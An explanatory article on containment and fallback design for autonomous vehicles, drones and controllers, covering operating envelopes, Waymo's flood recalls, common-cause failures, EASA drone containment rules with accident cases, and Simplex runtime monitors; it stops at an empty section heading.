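# Containment and fallback design for autonomous systems in unforeseen situations

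## What operating envelopes, fallbacks and common-cause failures are

Containment and fallback design is the part of safety engineering that deals with autonomous systems in conditions their designers did not plan for. An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step, such as a driverless taxi, a drone or an AI agent that edits files on a company's computers. Containment means limiting what the system may do. A fallback is what the system or a person does when normal operation cannot safely continue. Much of the vocabulary comes from standards for road vehicles, and it applies fairly well to other machines.

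A delivery robot carrying groceries across a town on a wet evening might slow at the kerb of a street flooded by a backed-up drain. Its training data contained no flooded streets, its map shows dry tarmac, and the flat, dark water looks much like a road.

Its designers restricted it to mapped pavements and marked crossings in one district, rain up to a certain intensity, and walking pace. This set of permitted conditions and actions is the operating envelope, formally called the operational design domain for road vehicles. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition of SAE International, an engineering society whose terms much of the industry uses. The definition covers the conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function", including geography, time of day and features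 of the road or traffic.

It can be hard to tell whether the robot has left its envelope. A runtime monitor, the component that checks during operation whether the system is still within safe limits, can test for standing water if the designers listed it as a condition to avoid. If nobody thought of standing water, every check passes, because the rain is moderate and the crossing is on the map. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) collects nearly 30 reasons why a self-driving car might have to break off a journey and sorts them into failures inside the domain, arrivals at its edge, and a last group headed "unexpected, unconsidered by design". Flooding is in the first group, with flash ice and fog banks. For the invented robot, it belongs in the last group only because the designers hadn't thought of it. *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO, 2024), the international standard for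 emergency stops by automated cars, does not cover the decision to begin a stop, because the industry has no general agreement on how to classify the triggers.

Suppose the robot does detect that something is wrong, and its fallback begins. FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded vocabulary for automated transport, defines fallback to include both a person taking over the driving and a system bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, the stable, usually stopped state that a vehicle's fallback aims to reach. The movement that gets it there is the minimal risk manoeuvre. In this case, the robot backs two metres away from the kerb (the manoeuvre) and stands by a wall with its lights flashing (the condition). Then it sends its camera picture to a worker in an office. If the worker tells it to wait, or approves a detour that the robot has computed, that is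 remote assistance, and the robot still does its own steering. If the worker takes the controls, that is a handover, in which control passes from the automated system to a person. Some machines also have a backup controller, a simpler, verified controller that takes over from a complex one.

### Why stopping is only one end state

The robot by the wall did well, but a real vehicle did worse on 20 April 2026, when an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, Waymo stated that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt. Stopping at the water's edge would have been better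 than slowing down.

Stopping can also cause harm. On 18 November 2026, a Waymo car in San Francisco stopped short of water spouting from manhole covers on Oak Street, blocking one of the few passable lanes and making the traffic jam worse (Barmann, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, 2026).

A minimal risk condition must reduce the risk of a crash, but the definition doesn't require the remaining risk to be acceptable. Brettin and colleagues reserve the term "safe state" for a state without unreasonable risk. Earlier simulations by some of them support this strict usage. They simulated a remotely driven car that loses its radio link on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. After varying the braking and the following vehicle's reaction time, they concluded that, on their assumptions, this fallback could count as unsafe. ISO describes the manoeuvre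 used to reach a minimal risk condition as a search for the safest achievable stop rather than the quickest, and allows it to break a traffic rule.

The risk posed by a stopped vehicle depends heavily on where it stands. Kröger and Brettin say that a car stopped in a motorway lane should usually rejoin the traffic or drive slowly to the shoulder, although the remote operator's link may drop during the attempt, or a damaged car may swerve into the next lane. The shoulder is safer, but may not stay safe as traffic changes. An operator can therefore face two unacceptable options. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should perhaps not drive at all where it could only stop in a bad place. This rule is demanding, since it would bar the invented robot from every street with a narrow pavement, and the evidence behind it is qualitative. They worked through five of their reasons in two brainstorming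 sessions with at most eight participants, and the risk levels in their diagrams are illustrative.

A less drastic answer is a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, argued that automated vehicles need several such conditions because they degrade in different ways. A robot with one dirty camera can still drive slowly home along a route it knows. If all its cameras fail, it may be able to reach a wall it detected a second earlier, and if its wheels lose power, it stays where it is. The hierarchy ranks these end states by how much they restrict the vehicle, and the system chooses the least restrictive one it can still reach safely. According to Kröger and Brettin's summary of the proposal, whether an end state is acceptable depends on how often vehicles resort to it,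 how risky the position is, and how reliably someone recovers them from it.

A system's fallbacks need not include stopping. Kröger and Brettin also describe earlier work on "restricted" operational design domains, in which a car with reduced abilities keeps driving under tighter limits, and on very small domains for rare conditions, such as driving more slowly in freezing weather. Engineers call a system fail-degraded if it keeps working below its normal performance and stays safe, and fail-safe if it gives up its function but still reaches a safe state. Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, tried a method for this kind of graceful degradation on parcel delivery, in a laboratory and on a test field.

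*Vehicle anomalous-condition response during autonomous driving* (Kotte, Maus and Srinivasan, 2022) is a patent that describes one way for a vehicle to choose a fallback manoeuvre. The vehicle's computer keeps a list of manoeuvres ranked by expected risk and updates the distance to the end point of each. When a fault appears, its type sets a limit on how much farther the vehicle may travel, and the computer selects the best-ranked manoeuvre that ends within that limit. For example, a slow puncture might allow two kilometres, enough to reach a car park, while a failing brake might allow only enough distance to reach the next gap at the kerb. The method depends on a correct diagnosis. A robot that mistakes water for tarmac detects no fault, so it sets no limit and never consults the list.

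Standards so far cover only the bottom of the hierarchy. ISO's 2024 document sets requirements and tests only for a straight stop and a stop within the lane. ISO also classifies stops on the shoulder, but the second part, which covers them, was still a draft when Kröger and Brettin wrote. They also found that neither the regulations nor the mandatory standards gave detailed rules for what should happen after the stop.

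### Four responses to a known flaw

By the next morning the delivery company knows that its robots cannot recognise deep water. It has four options, which it can combine.

- It can restrict the robots, which means narrowing the operating envelope while they stay in service. It might cancel trips in heavy rain or delete low-lying streets from the map.
- It can roll back to an earlier version of the software. This helps if a recent update introduced the flaw. Here no version ever recognised floods, so a rollback gains nothing and throws away whatever the later versions fixed.
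- It can repair the software or hardware. Of the four, only this removes the flaw itself, but it takes time, and the new version needs testing of its own.
- It can withdraw the robots, taking them out of service altogether, for an afternoon or for good.

Waymo used several of these after the San Antonio flood. On the same day, it used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow what its filing calls its cars' "approved scope of operation" everywhere, excluding more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. It also temporarily withdrew its cars from San Antonio, in what Traffic Technology Today described as the company's longest stoppage in the city to date. A repair was still in development in May. Storms in November led to two more temporary withdrawals, both in the San Francisco Bay Area. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm,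 flooding* (2026) covered the suspension on the day of the Oak Street jam, and ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) covered a pause that began on 23 November, ahead of forecast rain.

The San Antonio flood also led to a safety recall. In US vehicle law, a safety recall is a formal duty to remedy a defect and file the related paperwork, and a company can often meet it with a software update while every vehicle stays on the road. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the flood recall on 24 April, four days after the restriction had reached all 3,791 affected systems. Waymo owns the vehicles, so it had no outside owners to notify. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the regulator, NHTSA, still required Waymo to describe a final remedy in an amended filing and reminded it to send eight quarterly reports and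 then three annual ones. Waymo said the recall would not disrupt its service in Houston.

Waymo issued an earlier recall because some of its cars, after stopping for a school bus, would set off again while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that every affected vehicle already had the updated software when Waymo filed. The company had answered this recall with a repair and the later one, for the time being, with a restriction. Readers can't tell from a headline about 3,791 "recalled" robotaxis how many were taken off the road.

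### Common-cause failure and the beta-factor model

Perhaps forty of the delivery company's robots approach flooded crossings that evening, all with the same software and the same map. If one mistakes water for tarmac, the others probably will too. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components or copies fail from one shared cause. A harmless one happened in Chicago in 2026, when several delivery robots clogged a sidewalk. Their operator, Coco, said a deployment error had made them reroute simultaneously as they left their station, according to ABC13 Houston's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Insurers worry about failures that lead to many claims from one event, and call their exposure to them accumulation.

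Common-cause failures are a more serious problem for fallbacks, because a fallback is useful only if it works when the main system fails. The beta-factor model is the simplest way to quantify the problem. It divides each component's failures into those that affect it alone and a share, β, that comes from a common cause. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a reference page from an engineering software company, gives the central assumption that every component in the group fails at once when the common cause occurs.

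Take two channels, a main one and a backup, each of which fails with probability Q when called upon. The chance that both fail is

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term is the probability that a shared cause disables both channels, and the second is the probability that they fail separately on the same demand. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, β is zero and both channels fail together once in a million demands. If β is 0.05, one failure in twenty has a shared cause. The first term is then 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in 100,000, and the second is 0.00095 squared, or about 0.09 in 100,000. Both channels therefore fail together about 5.1 times in 100,000 demands, roughly fifty times as often as if they were independent. PTC's version omits the second term, which makes little difference here.

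| β | Both channels fail, per million demands | Chance that the backup fails once the main channel has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 0.05 | 51 | 5.1% |
| 0.2 | 201 | 20.1% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100% |

The right-hand column is perhaps more useful. A designer who assumes independence expects the backup to fail in one in a thousand emergencies, but with β at 0.05 it fails in about one in twenty.

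Adding more identical channels does not help much. A third would cut the probability that all fail independently to one in a billion, but with β at 0.05 all three would still fail together about 5 times in 100,000, because a shared cause disables all of them. Kröger and Brettin cite the nuclear industry's experience that extremely low failure probabilities require diversity, such as emergency diesel generators of different designs, and not just more generators. Diversity costs money and adds complexity, and it protects only against failures whose causes the designs do not share. For example, two teams that both overlook floods can write different programs that both fail to handle them.

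The model is crude. It cannot represent a cause that disables two channels out of three, and β is hard to estimate for a new machine with a short record. A single average also hides the conditions in which failures coincide, which matter most here. Two sensors that fail independently on dry days may both fail in the same downpour. For a flaw in the design itself, β is close to 1, since two computers running the same program on the same camera image will return the same wrong answer.

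A human fallback can fail from the same cause as the system it backs up. Kröger and Brettin point out that a remote operator's main source of data about a stationary car is the car's own driving system, including its sensors, so the operator may be looking at the flood through the same camera that misread it. Brettin and colleagues consider a car that calls a remote operator because it cannot handle a construction site. If the radio link fails halfway through, the operator cannot steer and the automated system is already outside its domain, so neither may be able to carry out a proper minimal risk manoeuvre. A shortage of staff can also be a shared weakness. Barmann reports that during the San Francisco storm, a passenger whose car had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half could no longer reach Waymo's support line, and guessed that too many people were calling at once. This is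 only one rider's guess, but it is plausible, because a single storm can stop many cars that all need help from the same few people.

The same five questions apply whether the system is a robot, an airliner or an AI model:

1. Who notices that the system has left its operating envelope? In the invented street it may be nobody, until water reaches the motor.
2. What may the system still do? It might wait by the wall, creep home or try another street, and someone has to have decided this before the rain.
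3. Who takes over, and how many other robots are calling that person at the same moment?
4. What does the fallback share with the thing that failed? Here the list would start with the camera, the map and the radio network.
5. Who pays: the customer, the driver stuck behind the robot, the company that runs it, the company that wrote its software, or an insurer?

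## Drones: keeping a failed aircraft inside a set volume

A drone with a fault can only fly on, land or fall, and its crew may have only seconds to work out what is wrong. European drone rules therefore focus largely on limiting where a failed aircraft can come down, whatever the cause of the failure.

The method behind those rules is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, a group of aviation authorities that drafts common rules for unmanned aircraft, set out version 2.5 in *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024). EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, adopted that version in September 2025 through *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) and left version 2.0 in force beside it. EASA's running list of amendments, *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM)*, records a further update on 20 November 2026.

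The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) covers flights that are too risky for the simple rules on small drones but don't need a fully certified aircraft. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (September 2025) gives a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. Containment, one of the formal requirements for reaching that target, covers all the equipment and procedures that keep a drone within a set volume of air and a strip of ground around it.

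### From the planned flight to the ground outside

The innermost space is the flight geography, where the drone flies in normal operation. The contingency volume surrounds it. A drone there is in an abnormal situation but still under control, and the crew must bring it back or land it safely. The two spaces together form the operational volume, which is the drone's operating envelope in geographic terms.

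When a drone reaches the outer edge of the operational volume, the crew should stop trying to rescue the flight and start emergency procedures, which usually means ending the flight. The drone should then come down within the ground risk buffer, a strip of land around the operational volume. The adjacent ground area lies beyond the buffer and is where a drone might crash if it keeps flying out of control (a "fly-away"). EASA sets the outer limit of this area at the distance the drone covers in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km.

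EASA's simple starting rule is that the buffer should be at least as wide as the operational volume is high. If the operational volume reaches 120 m, the buffer should be at least 120 m wide. EASA's worked formula adds half the width of the drone, so a drone 1.5 m across needs a buffer of 120.75 m.

The height in this rule includes the contingency volume. Suppose the highest planned altitude is 120 m and the drone is a multirotor flying at 10 m/s. EASA's sample calculation adds 1 m for altimeter error, 7 m for the climb during one second of pilot reaction, and about 5 m for the height the drone gains as it converts forward speed into altitude. This raises the top of the operational volume to about 133 m and widens the buffer to about 134 m. The contingency volume also extends 22 m sideways, to allow for position errors, reaction time and braking. A crew that wants to fly up to the edge of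 a field must account for both the 22 m and the buffer, or about 156 m of land beyond the edge.

The one-to-one rule gives a slow multirotor more room than it needs. If its motors stop at a height of 120 m while it is flying at about 10 m/s, it falls for about five seconds and travels roughly 50 m forward. EASA accepts this shorter distance if the operator can justify it. At 30 m/s, however, the aircraft would travel almost 150 m, which is more than the 120 m the rule provides.

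A fixed-wing drone needs a much larger buffer if it can glide after a failure. In EASA's example, the drone loses power at about 150 m and glides 20 m forward for every metre it drops, so it needs a buffer of 2,990 m. If the emergency system also locks the control surfaces so that the aircraft cannot glide, 151 m is enough. A drone descending under a parachute drifts with the wind. If it sinks at 5 m/s from 120 m, it is in the air for 24 seconds, and a 10 m/s wind carries it 240 m in that time.

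EASA allows people to be on the land under the buffer. The operator sets the risk class of the whole flight based on the most densely populated part of the land under the operational volume and the buffer. A wider buffer may take in a housing estate and push the flight into a higher class, in which case the operator can shrink the planned flight area before take-off.

### How strong the containment must be

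SORA has three levels of containment: low, medium and high. The required level depends on the size and speed of the drone, the average population density of the adjacent area, and any large outdoor gathering within 1 km of the operational volume. It also depends on the flight's SAIL, a score from I to VI for how much evidence the operator must give that the flight will stay under control. The table shows EASA's requirements for flights at SAIL I or II with no gathering of 40,000 people or more nearby.

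| Drone size (top speed) | Under 50 people per km² | Under 500 | Under 5,000 | Under 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 m (25 m/s) | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Up to 3 m (35 m/s), buildings give no protection | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Up to 8 m (75 m/s) | Low | Medium | High | Not allowed |
| Up to 20 m (120 m/s) | Medium | High | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Up to 40 m (200 m/s) | High | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

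A higher SAIL lowers the containment requirement because the operator has already had to show that the drone is much less likely to go out of control. An 8 m drone next to a dense city district is not allowed at SAIL III, needs medium containment at SAIL IV and needs only low containment at SAIL V.

Low and medium containment have the same limit on leaving the operational volume. The designer must show either that no probable single failure, in the drone or in any outside system that supports the flight, could take the drone out of the volume, or that the probability of leaving is below 10⁻³ per flight hour. A failure is probable if engineers expect it at least once in the life of the item. For high containment, the designer must show either that no remote single failure could take the drone out or that the probability of leaving is below 10⁻⁴ per flight hour. A remote failure is one that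 engineers don't expect in the life of any one drone but do expect several times across all drones of that type.

These limits are not very strict on their own. A company whose drones fly 1,000 hours a day could stay just inside the low limit and still have one leave its volume almost daily. The method relies on the next two requirements to stop most of these exits from hurting anyone. At every level, the crew or the equipment must end the flight as soon as the drone leaves the operational volume. At the medium and high levels, no single failure may take the drone beyond the buffer, and EASA offers no probability figure as an alternative. The CAA's *COR*, the British version of the requirements, has the same four criteria: staying in the volume, ending the flight on exit, sizing the buffer and staying inside it.

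The single-failure conditions don't cover design mistakes, which can be hidden common causes. EASA notes that errors may cause failures but are not themselves failures, so a program that mishandles a bad compass reading doesn't count as a single failure under the high-level limit. EASA partly addresses this, at medium and high containment only, by requiring a recognised development standard for software whose errors could lead directly to a flight beyond the buffer. A good development process makes such mistakes rarer, but it doesn't make the fallback independent of them.

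### What each fallback shares with the drone

A geofence is a boundary, set by coordinates in the drone's software, that makes the drone turn back or stop. It needs no pilot and can respond faster than the one second that EASA allows for a pilot to react. But it usually gets the drone's position from the same satellite receiver that guides the flight. If the receiver places the drone 200 m west of its true position, the fence is also off by 200 m, and the drone can cross the real boundary without triggering an alarm.

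Return to home, which flies the drone back to its take-off point, is a good response to a lost radio link because it doesn't depend on the link. The drone still needs a known position and heading, working motors and enough battery, and investigators have found several cases in which it had already lost one of these.

In 2021 a drone took off at Darling Harbour in Sydney, stopped responding to its pilot, accelerated to its maximum speed and smashed a hotel window. Flying glass slightly injured a guest. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that electromagnetic interference had made the compass fail. The failure left the drone uncontrollable and disabled its automatic return to home, so that function could not have helped even if something had triggered it.

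In two British cases, the pilots did command the fallback, but the drones did not return. *DJI M600 Pro* (2020), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes a drone that was surveying a construction site in Wallsend in 2019 when a GPS-compass error forced it into a mode that required manual flying. By the time the pilot and observer realised that it was not responding to the return command, it had drifted behind a line of trees, and it hit the roof of a house. In Rugby in 2021, magnetic interference left another drone without a heading reference, which the AAIB found prevented it from responding to the return command. The drone then lost its radio link, drifted over a congested area and came down in a tree.

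The pilot needs return to home because the drone has lost track of its heading, but return to home relies on that same heading. For this kind of fault, β in the beta-factor model, the share of failures that disable a system and its backup together, is close to 1. Three investigated accidents can't show how often return to home works, and it may well succeed in most cases where the drone has only lost its control link.

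A parachute doesn't need satellite navigation, a compass or motors. It also doesn't need the radio link if its own sensor detects the fall. It loses much of this independence if it relies on the flight computer for power or for the trigger signal. A gust that pushed the drone out of its volume will also keep pushing it as it descends under the parachute.

Flight termination, the most drastic of these measures, makes the aircraft fall by cutting the motors or, on a winged drone, setting the controls so that it cannot glide. EASA names an independent termination system as one way to meet the rule that no single failure may take a drone past the buffer. To be independent, the system has to have its own battery, receiver and means of detecting that the drone has left its volume. If termination starts only when the main satellite receiver registers a crossing, a false position that lets the drone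 leave its volume also prevents termination.

A tether shares less with the drone's other systems than any other fallback. EASA accepts one at all three containment levels if it is short enough to keep the drone inside the volume, can bear 1.5 times the largest expected load, and cannot be cut by the propellers. Tethers are unsuitable for longer flights, such as parcel deliveries across a town.

### The kill switch at Goodwood

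AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021) shows that a separate termination device can still have much in common with the system it is supposed to stop. On 4 July 2019, an Australian company demonstrated a prototype racing drone, with four rotors and a take-off weight of 95 kg, to about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. The pilot lost control about 65 seconds into the demonstration. A colleague sent the kill command from a laptop, but it had no effect.

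The drone had no satellite positioning and no return-to-home function. Its designers had programmed it to level itself and hold its last throttle setting if the link failed. When the link did fail, that setting made it climb. It rose to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, until the battery ran down. It then fell into a wheat field 40 m from occupied houses and about 700 m outside its permitted area, without hurting anyone.

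The kill switch had its own battery and radio frequency, and the company described it in its safety case as part of a highly redundant design. But it worked by opening a relay in the flight controller's power supply, and the two circuits were in the same box. Staff had moved that box from the other drone after that drone landed hard the day before. A knock or a strong vibration could have damaged both circuits at once.

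The company had wired the relay to stay closed if the kill switch lost power, so that a broken kill switch would not bring down a working drone. This also allowed the drone to fly with a kill switch that had no power. The switch had no two-way link, so the crew could discover a lost connection only by trying to use the switch. They had tested it successfully before take-off, but their signal check around the flying area the previous day had covered only the flight controls.

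The AAIB could not establish why the pilot lost control, partly because the drone carried no recorder. After investigators reattached a relay and a power lead that had come off the circuit board, the kill switch worked every time they tried it. Damage inside the shared box could explain both the loss of control and the kill switch's failure, but so could two separate radio problems. The Goodwood accident is therefore good evidence that a shared weakness existed, but weaker evidence that it caused the accident.

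The AAIB thought it would have been safer for the kill switch to operate automatically as soon as the control link failed. It similarly noted that if the relay had been wired the other way, a failed kill switch would have cut the power and dropped the drone into the display area. Both changes would crash more working drones, which is reasonable only if nobody is underneath.

The Civil Aviation Authority might have caught the problem, but it neither met the company nor inspected the drone before the accident flight. That should worry anyone relying on low containment for a flight at SAIL I, II or III, because the applicant only has to declare that the design meets the limits, and EASA accepts a short written justification from the designer. EASA must verify the design beforehand only if the containment is high or the flight is at SAIL IV or above.

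### Where a buffer cannot help

A major strength of SORA's approach is that nobody has to predict the fault. The AAIB never found the cause of the Goodwood accident, but a working termination system could still have brought the drone down near the runway. However, the buffer is only sufficient if the drone has kept to its speed and height limits. If the drone was flying at its permitted 11 m/s and 20 m height, the crew had 2.1 seconds to cut the power and keep it within the 45 m safety zone. The drone reached 25 m/s during the display, and at that speed it would have travelled 50 m even if the crew had cut the power instantly.

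The assumptions about the land beyond the buffer are less reliable. EASA uses the average population of the adjacent area because it treats the direction and duration of a fly-away as random. But drones in the British cases drifted with the wind, so using the average understates the risk to a town directly downwind. The AAIB warned that a stronger wind at Goodwood could have carried the drone over the city of Chichester.

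Three minutes is also short compared with how long an escaped drone can fly. The Goodwood report mentions a 25 kg fixed-wing drone that escaped during a test in Latvia in May 2020 with enough fuel for 90 hours. Officials closed the airspace around Riga airport while they searched for the drone, which turned up in a forest 13 days after take-off. For a drone with its speed of about 70 km/h, SORA would count the people within 5 km.

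A city may have no suitable buffer. AAIB's *DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2022) covers a police flight over Poole on which one of the drone's two batteries disconnected. The drone automatically limited its speed to protect itself, but this left it slower than the wind, and it drifted out of sight. It then lost contact and began an automatic landing when the battery ran low. The landing function worked, but the drone hit the wall of a house on the way down and ended up on a balcony.

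Fleets are another weak point. SORA assesses an operation, but its limits for leaving the volume apply to a single drone. A faulty update could send a hundred drones over the same boundary at once, when the buffer beyond it is sized for one. For displays in which many drones fly together, EASA recommends assessing such common-cause failures (which it calls common-mode failures) separately, but gives no number for them.

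SORA also leaves out liability and insurance. The operator has to declare in the application that any applicable insurance will be in place, but the method doesn't determine who pays for damage the drone causes.

Even a small drone can kill someone when it falls. According to an oil-industry tool cited by the AAIB, a blunt 5 kg object dropped from about 3 m could be fatal. Ending the flight is therefore a safe fallback only when the ground below is clear enough and nobody is on board. SORA excludes flights that carry people, which need a fallback that can keep the aircraft in the air.

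## Simplex: a simple backup controller for a complex one

An aircraft with people on board, or a car in fast traffic, often needs a fallback that keeps it under control instead of ending the trip immediately. The Simplex architecture is one way to provide this. It has a simple controller ready to take over from a complex one, where a controller turns sensor readings into commands such as steering and braking. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the architecture in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) explains that the combined system keeps the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complex one.

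Simplex has three parts. The complex controller runs the machine in normal operation. It may be a neural network trained to drive, and it performs well, but engineers can't prove that it will never give a dangerous command. The backup controller performs worse but is simple enough for engineers to prove that it can bring the machine back to safety from any state in a certain set, called its recovery region. For a car, a state might consist of its speed and its distance from the next obstacle. The runtime monitor checks at short, regular intervals whether the machine is about to leave that region. If so, it gives control to the backup, and it can return control to the complex controller once the machine has recovered.

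The same idea works for ordinary software. A company could run a fast, untested sorting program, check whether the list is in order, and sort it again with a slow but proven program if it isn't. A bad sort only causes a delay, but a car's acceleration can't be undone. The car's monitor therefore has to anticipate danger and switch to the backup while there is still enough room for the backup to keep the car safe.

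The backup has a different design from the complex controller, so a bug in the complex controller won't necessarily affect it. The backup can also take over almost immediately, whereas a driver who is handed control must first work out what is happening.

### The switching rule

At every check, the backup takes over immediately unless it could still recover after the worst command the complex controller could give before the next check.

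The proof covers one interval between checks at a time. If the machine passed the last check, it is still inside the recovery region now, whatever the complex controller did in between, so the backup can still take over safely. If it passes again, the same argument covers the next interval. The argument doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so even a hostile one can't cause a crash, as long as the machine starts inside the recovery region and the backup, the monitor and their assumptions are sound.

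Suppose a car approaches a wall at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The complex controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the monitor checks every 0.2 seconds, and the backup brakes at 6 m/s². With speed v, acceleration a, interval T and braking b, the car needs this much room to continue for one more interval:

d = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b

The first two terms add up to 3.04 m, the distance the car covers before the next check if the complex controller accelerates as hard as it can. By then the car is moving at 15.4 m/s. The last term, 19.76 m, is its braking distance from that speed. The switch must therefore come about 22.8 m from the wall.

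| Road and time between checks | Travel before next check | Braking distance | Switching distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 0.2 s | 3.0 m | 19.8 m | 22.8 m |
| Ice that halves braking, 0.2 s | 3.0 m | 39.5 m | 42.6 m |
| Dry, 1 s | 16.0 m | 24.1 m | 40.1 m |

With a full second between checks, the car needs almost as much room on a dry road as it does on ice with frequent checks.

On ice, a monitor that assumes a dry road switches to the backup about 20 m too late. If the backup starts braking 22.8 m from the wall, the car hits it at about 9.4 m/s (34 km/h), even though every part has worked as its designers intended. The proof holds only while its model of the world is accurate, and here the monitor and the backup both rely on the same wrong figure for grip. The complex controller may also have used that figure to choose its speed, in which case one hidden error has defeated all three parts.

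### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement in fighter jets since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls an aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. The pilot corresponds to the complex controller, which is highly capable but impossible to verify. Defence Blog reported that the system runs in the background without pilot input and protects pilots who are distracted, overloaded or unconscious.

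*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes one of these saves, probably the fourth confirmed, in which the pilot had lost consciousness. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these. The F-35 received the technology in 2019.

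This is good evidence that an automatic takeover can work outside the laboratory, since an unconscious pilot can't pull out of a dive. It is weaker evidence about reliability, because a count of saves leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and times it pulled up unnecessarily.

The pilot can override Auto GCAS, which weakens the protection, since a disoriented pilot could override a correct recovery. But such a system can be wrong, for example if it has a false position or an outdated terrain map, and then the override may save the aircraft. The override helps less if the same false position also misleads the pilot.

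### The cost of switching too early

A designer could make the car in the braking example safe on ice by always assuming the road is icy. On a dry road, the backup would then take over 42.6 m from the wall and stop the car almost 24 m short of it. In a city, where the car is often close to parked cars and street corners, the backup would be driving much of the time.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. If engineers overestimate the recovery region, the monitor switches too late. If they underestimate it, the monitor switches too early and uses the complex controller less than it safely could. The paper's method computes several recovery regions in advance for different conditions, and the monitor combines the ones that fit the current situation. The monitor can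 also choose between several backup controllers. On a small wheeled robot, its decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. The method would help the car on ice only if the car could measure its grip.

Safety filters, an alternative to Simplex, change an unsafe command as little as possible instead of replacing the controller. Jäger and colleagues point out that small fluctuations near the edge of the safe region can rapidly switch a filter's corrections on and off. This "chattering" makes the machine move roughly and wears out its motors.

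Perception Simplex, an earlier design for self-driving cars whose neural networks may miss obstacles, was prone to needless stops. Its verified safety layer uses lidar, a laser range sensor, and a simple geometric method that is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. Detection of low obstacles is therefore certain only at short range, which limits the speed at which the car is guaranteed to stop in time. If the neural network misses an obstacle that the safety layer classifies as critical, the safety layer can only bring the car to a full stop.

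*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) passes information between the two layers in both directions. The safety layer sends the obstacle's position to the complex planner, which computes a new plan, and the car stops only if that plan fails the safety check as well. The neural network sends lane boundaries to the safety layer, which brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores anything farther to the side.

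Safety standards normally forbid a verified layer from using unverified information. Bansal and colleagues proved that their design keeps the original guarantee if the borrowed function is independent of the one that the safety layer protects. Here, lane detection and obstacle detection must not use each other's results. The design also rules out borrowing from an earlier processing stage that feeds the obstacle detector, because a fault there could cause errors in the detector and the safety layer at the same time.

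The team tested the lane link in simulation by making the network ignore a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed in all 10 runs with the network alone, while both safety designs stopped it in time in every run. When the obstacle was in the next lane, there were no crashes, but Perception Simplex completed only 1 of 10 routes because it kept braking unnecessarily. The new design completed 7. In a separate test of the replanning link, with an obstacle in the car's lane, the car completed 29 of 39 routes.

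These results depend on strong assumptions: obstacles don't move, sensors don't fail and lane detection is correct. The independence condition covers only data flow between functions. In the tests, a single driving model detected both lanes and obstacles from the same sensor data, so snow could plausibly disrupt both at once. Neither design guarantees safety in that case, but Synergistic Simplex is more vulnerable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lane fault leads to an unsafe command 20% of the time, a missed obstacle leads to one 90% of the time, and a lane fault causes an error in Synergistic Simplex's safety layer half the time. If both detectors fail, the chance of an unsafe command is 92% without a safety layer, 20% with Perception Simplex and 56% with Synergistic Simplex.

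Monitors can also intervene too rarely, because they enforce only the conditions that their designers wrote down. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car whose faulty route planner made it skip checkpoints, enter restricted zones or waste fuel. A Simplex monitor that checked only for driving hazards detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still finish its mission raised this to 73%. Such faults can also be dangerous, for example if the restricted zone is a street that the operator has closed because of flooding and a monitor that checks only for collisions lets the car drive into it.

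### Replacing the complex controller

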